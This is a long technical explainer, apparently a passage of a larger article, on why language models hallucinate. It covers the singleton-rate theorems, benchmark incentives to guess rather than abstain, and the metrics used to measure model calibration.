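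Accurate confidence does not prevent hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers, attach 0% confidence to each, and have no calibration error in the second sense. A model that was always right but reported 0% confidence would never hallucinate, yet it would have the largest possible calibration error.

The first sense is also a weak requirement, because a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite having learned nothing. The 2023 paper used a stricter version that compares probabilities across many bands instead of at one threshold, and applied it to facts rather than tokens. Kalai and Vempala explain why they chose facts by pointing to trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. These models are well calibrated token by token but mostly write gibberish.

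Both teams cite GPT-4 as evidence that base models are calibrated and post-trained ones less so. The data come from a multiple-choice exam, where the two senses of calibration nearly coincide because the model can only write A, B, C or D and exactly one is right. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this isn't the kind of calibration in their theorem. For open questions, the claim that δ is small rests mainly on the mathematics of the training loss.

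### Facts that appear only once

The general bound doesn't determine how large err_iiv is. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, one can estimate it from the training text using a method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays are about people who appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, there is about a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone who hasn't appeared at all. This probability is called the missing mass. The estimate uses the people seen once because they show how often new people were still appearing in the sample.

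For questions of this kind, Kalai and colleagues proved that any training method satisfies the following bound, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question, 364 for a birthday. (If questions differ in this respect, the smallest number counts.)

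"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This leaves out the formula's smaller terms, which matter unless the data set is very large. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum of 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million, but no bound for 10,000.

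Both percentages also count mentions rather than people. Someone whose birthday appears in 10,000 texts counts 10,000 times as much as someone whose birthday appears only in a single obituary. The error rate would probably be much higher on a test with one question per person.

The supplement to the article proves the bound by treating a birthday that never appears in the training data as if it were drawn at random after training. This works because such a birthday can't have influenced the model. A classifier fixed before the draw can do no better than a coin toss on that person's dates, on average, so err_iiv is at least about half the missing mass. The factor of 2 in the first theorem then raises the lower bound on the model's error rate to about the full missing mass.

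The supplement also describes a training method that comes very close to the bound. It memorizes every answer in the data. For everyone else, it abstains at the rate found in the training distribution and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is about 364/365 of the singleton rate, or 19.95% in the example.

That method shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the text gives that reply to 30% of questions about dates in obscure people's lives. A model that fits the text will also give it 30% of the time and make up a date the other 70%. It has learned how often writers say they don't know, which has little to do with which facts the model itself doesn't know.

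The original theorem of Kalai and Vempala has the same form, a singleton rate minus miscalibration and some small terms, but does not cover questions or abstention. It assumes that falsehoods far outnumber facts, that every unseen claim is equally likely to be true after training, and that all unseen claims have the same expected probability of appearing in text. *Innovation* (2026) drops the last assumption, and the error term then grows with the size of the training corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out.

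Real facts usually have more pattern than arbitrary ones. BERT-large, for example, at least narrowed Conti's birthplace to Italian cities. When names, dates and places are related like this, a model can do better than the bound for arbitrary facts suggests.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply to base models. Kalai and colleagues observed in the preprint that a program would never hallucinate if it had a list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. But it would predict text very poorly. Post-training can move a model toward such behavior while increasing δ, and Vempala said in a 2025 talk that in principle post-training could reduce hallucination to zero.

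The singleton bound explains made-up citations less well. Books and articles turn up in CVs, on publishers' sites, in indexes and in other people's references, so few should appear only once in the training data. The bound for citations is therefore close to zero, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations, and a US court fined lawyers $5,000 over invented cases. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, meaning that a neural network may be bad at storing a list of titles even if its training data contained every one.

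The general theorem covers errors from poor models, since a model that can't represent a distinction will also misclassify texts that depend on it. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts, apparently because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its reasoning and correctly counted one D. But the theorem gives no number for citations, because nobody can determine the misclassification rate from the training text.

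The same problem affects ordinary facts. The bound for singletons describes a learner that remembers everything it has been shown, and actual models, from nanochat to GPT-5, remember less. The bound is therefore a minimum for the error rate, and it may be a small part of the total.

### A test with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how many facts appeared only once in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 statements listing a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the increase the singleton rate alone would suggest, but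 miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it from the singleton rate.

They then trained four small transformers, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, fewer one-off facts meant fewer hallucinations.

The theory also implies that making a model fit its training text less well could make it more truthful. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training, which made the model overconfident about those examples. The smaller T5's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, though without the repetition it would have kept improving slightly.

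In both GPT-2 models the same step increased hallucination. They improved only if the repetition came at the start of training, and then by 8–10%. Since GPT-2 generates text in the same way as current chatbots, the smaller figure is probably the better guide. The study supports the direction of the theory, but its models are tiny by current standards and its facts artificial. (Kalai and Vempala were also its reviewers.)

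### Why a guess always pays

Post-training is supposed to correct the tendency to guess that models acquire in pretraining, but it only partly does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tendency persists because of how developers measure success.

Let q be the probability that a model's best answer is right. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0:

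expected score of answering = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

expected score of abstaining = 0

If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever q, the probability of being correct, is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model trained only to maximize its score should never abstain.

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. The expected score of answering becomes q − L(1 − q), which is positive only if

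q > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold.) An examiner can produce the same thresholds without penalties by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% sure.

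Grading answers only as right or wrong can favor a model that guesses over one that abstains. On the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. GPT-5-mini was less accurate because it abstained more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

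Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an abstention would probably score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors would score 5 or 6.

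These scores can shape a model indirectly or directly. The indirect effect comes through developers, who use the scores to choose among training data, methods and finished models, and so may reject a change that reduces wrong answers but also lowers accuracy slightly. The effect is direct if reinforcement learning itself uses a right-or-wrong reward, because each lucky guess then makes guessing more likely, while abstaining is never rewarded. In its summary of the preprint, OpenAI claims only the indirect effect and states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

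### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. They also gave each model a simple defense against hallucination. The model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know". Each cell below shows the average score per question without this check and with it:

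| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

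The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The second column grades the same answers with a penalty, subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. Gemini's wrong answers must therefore have fallen from 28% to 9% of the questions, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Most people would accept that trade for a medical question, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

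Once the rule is stated, the check helps every model at every penalty. At L = 0, however, it is a different check. Errors carry no penalty there, so the model has no reason to abstain and instead picks the better of its two answers. The improvement in the third column therefore doesn't show that the original check had stopped lowering accuracy.

Simply stating the rule, with a penalty of 1, raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did. Telling Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so its usual score understates its knowledge by a fair amount. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stakes rose.

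The models abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when a model was more than 75% confident. At L = 9, more than a tenth were wrong. The models either overestimated their chances of being right or didn't fully follow the rule, and the scores don't show which.

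### Are benchmarks the main cause?

The argument about benchmarks is less secure than the theorems. Russ Abbott's Substack reply to OpenAI's summary is subtitled "I don't buy it". The experiment shows that grading can determine whether a particular remedy looks worthwhile, but not that grading made the models guess. Testing that would require training the same model under both kinds of grading and comparing the results.

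GPT-5-mini and o4-mini come from the same company and faced much the same public benchmarks, yet GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini on 3%. Leaderboards evidently don't prevent a developer from training a model to abstain. Other parts of post-training may matter as much. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback could encourage guessing if the people who compare replies prefer a definite answer to "I don't know". The negative scores at high penalties also suggest that better incentives when a model answers aren't enough to stop the guessing, at least for models with this training.

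Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics also have a practical limit, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot for an elevator's weight limit won't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. The model has to infer that a wrong weight limit is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym, and a test that always states the penalty doesn't measure that ability. A test could measure it by asking ordinary questions and applying realistic penalties without stating them, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is.

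Leaderboards have begun to give abstention some weight. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests in version 4.0 and added AA-Omniscience, as The Decoder reported. Version 4.1 gave 8% of its weight to accuracy on that test and 4% to avoiding hallucinations, according to the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) listed in June 2026. Version 5.0.1 gives them 10% and 5%. The Artificial Analysis scoring table shows no credit for abstaining on the other eight evaluations, which make up the remaining 85% of the index.

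Within the remaining 15%, guessing does carry a cost, but an uneven one. Let a be a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate. AA-Omniscience then contributes 10a + 5(1 − h) points to the index. If the model answers one more question instead of abstaining, its expected contribution rises only if

q > 1/(3 − 2a − h)

For a model with 40% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, the threshold is about 59%, somewhat higher than under the net score. For Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% accuracy and a 57% hallucination rate, it is above 100%. This is because each further correct answer shrinks the pool of missed questions, so the same number of wrong answers becomes a larger share of it. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the test's questions, all of them ones on which it now abstains or is only partly right, its contribution would fall slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00.

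## How calibration is measured

A single answer can't show whether 70% confidence was justified, because the answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore collect many answers, each with a confidence and a grade. They then check whether confidence matches accuracy (calibration) and whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones (discrimination).

Two invented models show how far these can come apart. Each answers 100 questions and gets 65 right.

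| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| A | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| B | 0.65 | 100 | 65 | 65% |

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and calculate two averages for each bin m, which holds n(m) answers:

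acc(m) = right answers in the bin ÷ n(m)

conf(m) = sum of the confidences in the bin ÷ n(m)

For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal. Model A has one point on the diagonal, at 0.5, and one below it, at 0.9 confidence and 0.75 accuracy. Model B's only point is on the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a deviation from the diagonal can look as serious in a bin of three answers as in a bin of three thousand.

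Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the N answers:

ECE = Σ [n(m) ÷ N] × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

For A this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, and for B it is 0. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where a large gap in even one bin would be dangerous. For A it is 0.15.

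Neither number shows the direction of the error. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 models, therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy. For A, this is 0.74 − 0.65 = +0.09, and the plus sign means overconfidence. This signed gap equals A's ECE only because A isn't underconfident in any bin. If it were, the errors would partly cancel and the gap would be smaller than the ECE.

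Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Model B gets a perfect ECE by giving all 100 answers a confidence of 65%, its average accuracy, so readers can't tell from the confidence which 35 are wrong.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

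Brier = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (c(i) − y(i))²

Here c(i) is the confidence in answer i, and y(i) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.5 confidence, either adds 0.25. Model A scores (45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.226, and model B scores 0.2275.

This measure rewards honesty. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports c, the expected cost is

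q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when c equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. ECE isn't, since a constant such as B's can also bring it to zero.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a way of splitting the score that dates from 1973. With a for overall accuracy, the parts are

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

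reliability = Σ [n(m) ÷ N] × (conf(m) − acc(m))²

resolution = Σ [n(m) ÷ N] × (acc(m) − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is a reward for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. Uncertainty is the score a model would get by always reporting its average accuracy, as B does.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
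|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0135 | 0.0150 | 0.2275 | 0.2260 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |

A's sorting lowers its score by slightly more than its overconfidence raises it. Relabeling A's 0.9 as 0.75 would remove the overconfidence penalty and lower its score to 0.2125, while no relabeling can improve B's score.

But A's lead depends on the choice of score. The log score, which is also strictly proper, is −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. B does better on this score, with 0.647 to A's 0.670.

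Brier scores also depend on accuracy, because of the uncertainty term. On *Confidence Bench*, which has 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103. Opus was right 76.0% of the time and Gemini 82.7%, so if each had always given its own accuracy as its confidence, they would have scored 0.182 and 0.143. Opus beat this baseline by 0.079 and Gemini by only 0.040. By this measure, Opus's confidence was about twice as informative, and Gemini tied only because it was more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than its baseline of 0.247.

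Judging a method by calibration error alone can hide worse predictions. One published method for correcting the confidence of image classifiers had looked excellent by that measure. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) found that, on a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh but more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of misclassified images from 5% to 11%.

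### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. In practice one can skip the curve and count pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Model A has 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs. In 45 × 20 = 900 of them, the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. Another 45 × 15 + 20 × 20 = 1,075 are ties, which count half, so A scores (900 + 537.5) ÷ 2,275, or about 0.63. All of B's pairs are ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as random confidence scores would.

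Only the order of the confidences affects AUROC. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes AUROC as "indifferent to calibration". Dividing all of A's confidences by ten would leave its AUROC at 0.63, even though its confidence would then be 9% on answers that are right 75% of the time.

### Accuracy against the share of questions answered

A developer who wants a model to abstain when unsure sets a threshold t and withholds every answer below it. With C right answers and E wrong ones left, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) measures coverage, the share of questions answered:

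coverage = (C + E) ÷ N

Selective risk, E ÷ (C + E), is the error rate among attempted answers, and selective accuracy is 1 minus that risk. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage as the threshold is lowered gives a curve that is higher when a model withholds its wrong answers first. Model A is 75% accurate at 60% coverage and 65% accurate at full coverage. Model B is also 65% accurate at full coverage, but it can only answer everything or nothing, and withholding answers at random would leave its accuracy unchanged.

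One can summarize the curve by averaging the risk of the most confident answer, the two most confident, and so on up to all N, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) does:

area under the risk–coverage curve = (1 ÷ N) × Σ risk(i)

With ties in random order, this is about 0.27 for A and 0.35 for B. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) also reports the greatest coverage that keeps risk below a chosen limit. If a user requires 70% accuracy, a threshold lets A answer 60 questions and B none.

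The curve doesn't depend on calibration, because a developer can set the threshold after seeing the results. A model that has to apply a stated threshold itself does need calibrated confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores that decision as

utility = [(1 − t) × C − t × E] ÷ N

This is a rescaled version of the open rubrics' penalty for wrong answers. At a threshold of 0.7, A answers its 60 confident questions and scores 0.03, while B abstains throughout and scores 0. A does better here because it can separate the answers more likely to be correct from the rest. At 0.8, A still answers those 60 because its confidence in them is 90%, and this overconfidence lowers its score to −0.03, while B still scores 0.

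### Difficulties with free-text answers

All these formulas require each answer to be graded correctly. With free text, a grader has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", an example from Kadavath and colleagues. The model also splits its probability between the wordings, so neither probability alone measures its confidence that the answer is Washington. For this reason, Kadavath and colleagues showed the models lettered options when measuring calibration on multiple-choice questions.

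Language models grade answers fairly well. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, had two people check 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts. The two agreed with each other 93% of the time, and where they agreed, GPT-4o matched them 94.6% of the time. But even a small rate of grading errors can distort measured calibration. If a model is right on exactly 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and the grader gets a random 5% of its verdicts wrong, measured accuracy falls to 90.5% and the model looks overconfident by 4.5 points.

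ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose that A had got 30 of its 40 less confident answers right instead of 20. With the two confidence levels in separate bins, its ECE would be 0.19. With both in one wide bin, its average confidence would be 0.74 and its accuracy 0.75, for an ECE of 0.01. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, which avoids nearly empty bins when a model is confident about almost everything. Resin determines the bins from the data, requiring only that accuracy not fall as confidence rises. With fixed bins, the three parts of the Brier score may not add up exactly to the score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) gives a version in which they always do.

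In a small sample, chance alone makes a bin's accuracy differ from its confidence, and ECE counts every difference as an error. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 100 answers evenly over ten bins, its ECE would average about 0.10, which is worse than A's. In Siegert's simulations of 250 forecasts each, the usual estimates of reliability and resolution were both about 10% too high on average. A's overconfidence is still clear from 100 answers, because a model that was right 90% of the time at 0.9 confidence would hardly ever get only 45 of 60 right. A's lead of 0.0015 in Brier score is far too small to distinguish from chance.

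Abstentions can change all these scores even when a model's knowledge and its confidence in each answer stay the same. If A declined the 40 questions on which it has 0.5 confidence, its accuracy would rise to 75%, its ECE would rise to 0.15 and its AUROC would fall to 0.5. A model that was overconfident mainly on hard questions would look better calibrated if it declined them.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues guard against this by counting a refusal as a random pick with 25% confidence, the chance level with four options. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Refusal isn't always a sign of doubt, however. Most refusals came on questions about a specific word in a well-known text, such as a Harry Potter novel, and the majority of those cited copyright. A free-text question has no natural chance level, so calibration results on such questions mean little without the coverage.

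### Whether confidence survives a change of wording

A method can score well on all these measures while ignoring the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and a method that reported only how likely the question was to be answered correctly. The method gave every answer to a question the same confidence, whether right or wrong, yet its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83.

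They therefore propose three further measures, none of which requires knowing the right answer:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across ten wordings of the instruction, averaged over questions. The question stays the same, and only wordings that lead to an equivalent answer count.
- **Stability** is 1 minus the standard deviation across equivalent answers. The model answers each question ten times at temperature 0.7, GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning, and the largest group counts.
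- **Sensitivity** measures whether confidence changes when the meaning does. It is the average over questions of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|, where D is the mean difference in confidence between answers from the two groups named.

The study covered ten ways of obtaining confidence and 11 models, on four sets of questions. (It left out confidence based on agreement among repeated answers, because the new measures themselves rely on repeated answers.) These are results for PopQA, averaged over the models:

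| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The same, rescaled to fit past accuracy | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Classifier that reads only the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
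| Statistic of the model's attention | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The attention statistic is close to a real example of Model B, with the lowest ECE and the lowest AUROC in the table. Across all methods and question sets, robustness ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and stability from 0.89 to 1.00, but sensitivity never exceeded 0.28.

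High robustness and stability scores mean little on their own, since Model B would score 1 on both. Averages also hide some large differences between the scores of equivalent answers. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges, Llama-70B answered "Concave lens" in one sample and "Concave" in another. A classifier reading the model's internal state at the last token scored these answers 0.07 and 1.00, respectively.

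Sensitivity depends on the scale of the confidence scores. Rescaling the token probabilities left their AUROC at 0.84 but cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04 because it squeezed the numbers into a narrower range. Sensitivity also increases with any change in confidence, even one in the wrong direction or between two wrong answers. Xia and colleagues checked whether it tracks correctness. For the true-or-false method, it averaged 0.35 when one answer was right and the other wrong, and 0.23 when both had the same grade. For stated confidence, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.08.

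With an AUROC of 0.82, the classifier that takes only the question as input could work well for deciding which questions to pass to a person. It can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

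## Confidence read from token probabilities and repeated answers

A developer can get a confidence score without asking the model to write one. Three signals are common: the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability the model gives to "True" when shown its own answer, and how often the model gives the same answer over repeated attempts. They differ greatly in how much compute they need, and post-training degrades some of them much more than others.

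### The probability of the answer

One measure of confidence is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model computes these as it generates the answer, so a developer who can see them doesn't need to run the model again. But each additional token multiplies the result by a number below 1, so a full sentence scores lower than a bare name. Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty for length and also brings back the problem in the singer's birthday example, where ten routine tokens outweighed a doubtful date.

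A low probability can mean that the model is uncertain of the answer or only that it gives more probability to another wording. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), T5 was asked how to describe Addison, who had practiced for months for a driver's exam. It gave the listed answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated" a probability of 0.94.

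Lettered options avoid both problems because each answer is a single token with fixed wording. Most of the early evidence on calibration therefore comes from multiple-choice tests.

### From T5 to GPT-4

Jiang and colleagues asked whether the confidence of T5, BART and GPT-2 matched their accuracy. They measured confidence by dividing the probability of the model's chosen answer by the total for all the candidates. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". The scores clustered near 0 and 1 and were often wrong. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 assigned practically all the probability to respiration and practically none to photosynthesis.

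Jiang and colleagues mostly tested models outside the closed-book zero-shot setting. Many of the questions came with a passage, and some models, such as UnifiedQA, had already been trained on questions and answers. The researchers left out free-form answers because they found them too hard to grade.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found much better calibration in Anthropic's base models, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the biggest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy. Calibration was typically good zero-shot and improved with five solved examples and with model size. Most of these questions were closed-book, though a few test sets, such as QuALITY, supply a text to read.

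The good result depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. The 52-billion-parameter model avoided that option even when it was correct, and 20 solved examples didn't fix this. So the model could divide its probability sensibly among concrete candidates but was poor at recognizing when all of them were wrong. This weakness matters more on open questions, where the right answer may not be among the candidates.

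OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, sorted the probabilities the model gave to options A to D into bins, and plotted the accuracy in each bin. The base model's points lay near the diagonal, where probability equals accuracy, but the post-trained model's did not. The questions were closed-book. OpenAI doesn't mention solved examples in the chart's caption, though it included five in the prompts for GPT-4's overall MMLU score.

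GPT-4 was still far better calibrated than GPT-3.5. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right 55% of the time.

In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the before-and-after comparison on six open models, using zero-shot, closed-book MMLU prompts. The average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 after post-training, and 0.22 when the prompt also used the chat template. The error rose much less for Llama 3.1 70B (from 0.057 to 0.109) than for Gemma 3 4B (from 0.062 to 0.421).

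Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in a model trained with human feedback, and suggested that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. That resembles sampling at a low temperature, so they tried undoing it. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three test sets. (With four options, this turns a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% into about 68% for the favorite and 11% for each of the others.)

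Newer models may be harder to recalibrate. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested base, post-trained and reasoning models on four multiple-choice sets, with three solved examples per prompt. Many of the post-trained models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one answer letter on almost every question. Rescaling can't recover which answers were doubtful if every answer has a confidence of practically 1.

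Models that reason before answering fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and the probability for the final answer likewise concentrated on one letter. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options at length, and their probabilities stayed spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect the split comes from differences in training, which the developers haven't disclosed.

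The loss is less severe for short factual answers. In Xia and colleagues' tests on PopQA, token probabilities were badly calibrated but still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Temperature scaling can help here because the scores are mostly in the right order and only their level is off.

### Showing the model its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model judge an answer it had already produced. They prompted it with the question, the proposed answer, and a choice between (A) true and (B) false. They call the probability the model assigns to "(A)" P(True). Computing it takes one more short pass through the model, and it largely avoids the wording problem, because an answer can get a high P(True) even if the model was unlikely to word it that way.

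The 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) was well calibrated on answers taken from multiple-choice tests, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. When the model judged its own free-text answers zero-shot, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model's own errors are the ones it rates as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

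In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, two additions to the prompt helped models judge their own answers. The first showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. For a question about the third US president, the model might see James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, and then be asked whether Monroe is correct. The second added 20 solved examples of such judgments, which made P(True) reasonably well calibrated. These examples mainly improved calibration and did less for discrimination. For free-text answers, the claim in the paper's title therefore depends on few-shot prompts.

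After post-training, models typically fail in the opposite way. Many of the models that Müller and colleagues tested gave their own long answers a P(True) near 1, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) also depends on who appears to have given the answer. It was 16 points higher on average when they placed an answer in the assistant's part of the conversation than when they placed the same answer in the user's part.

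A related measure, P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, predicted from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, using a prompt with ten solved examples. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then trained the model, with a small added output, to predict these labels.

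This requires thousands of graded questions, but afterwards a score costs a single pass, before the model has written anything. It worked well on new trivia questions and less well elsewhere:

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
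| LAMBADA (last word of a story) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

On LAMBADA, the predictor trained on trivia gave uniformly low scores, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always predicting 50%. P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether this model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predictor was somewhat better at predicting its own model's successes, so at least part of the signal is specific to the model.

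### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai, we can tell it was guessing without seeing its token probabilities. Counting how often each answer recurs gives a confidence score, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" must be counted as the same answer.

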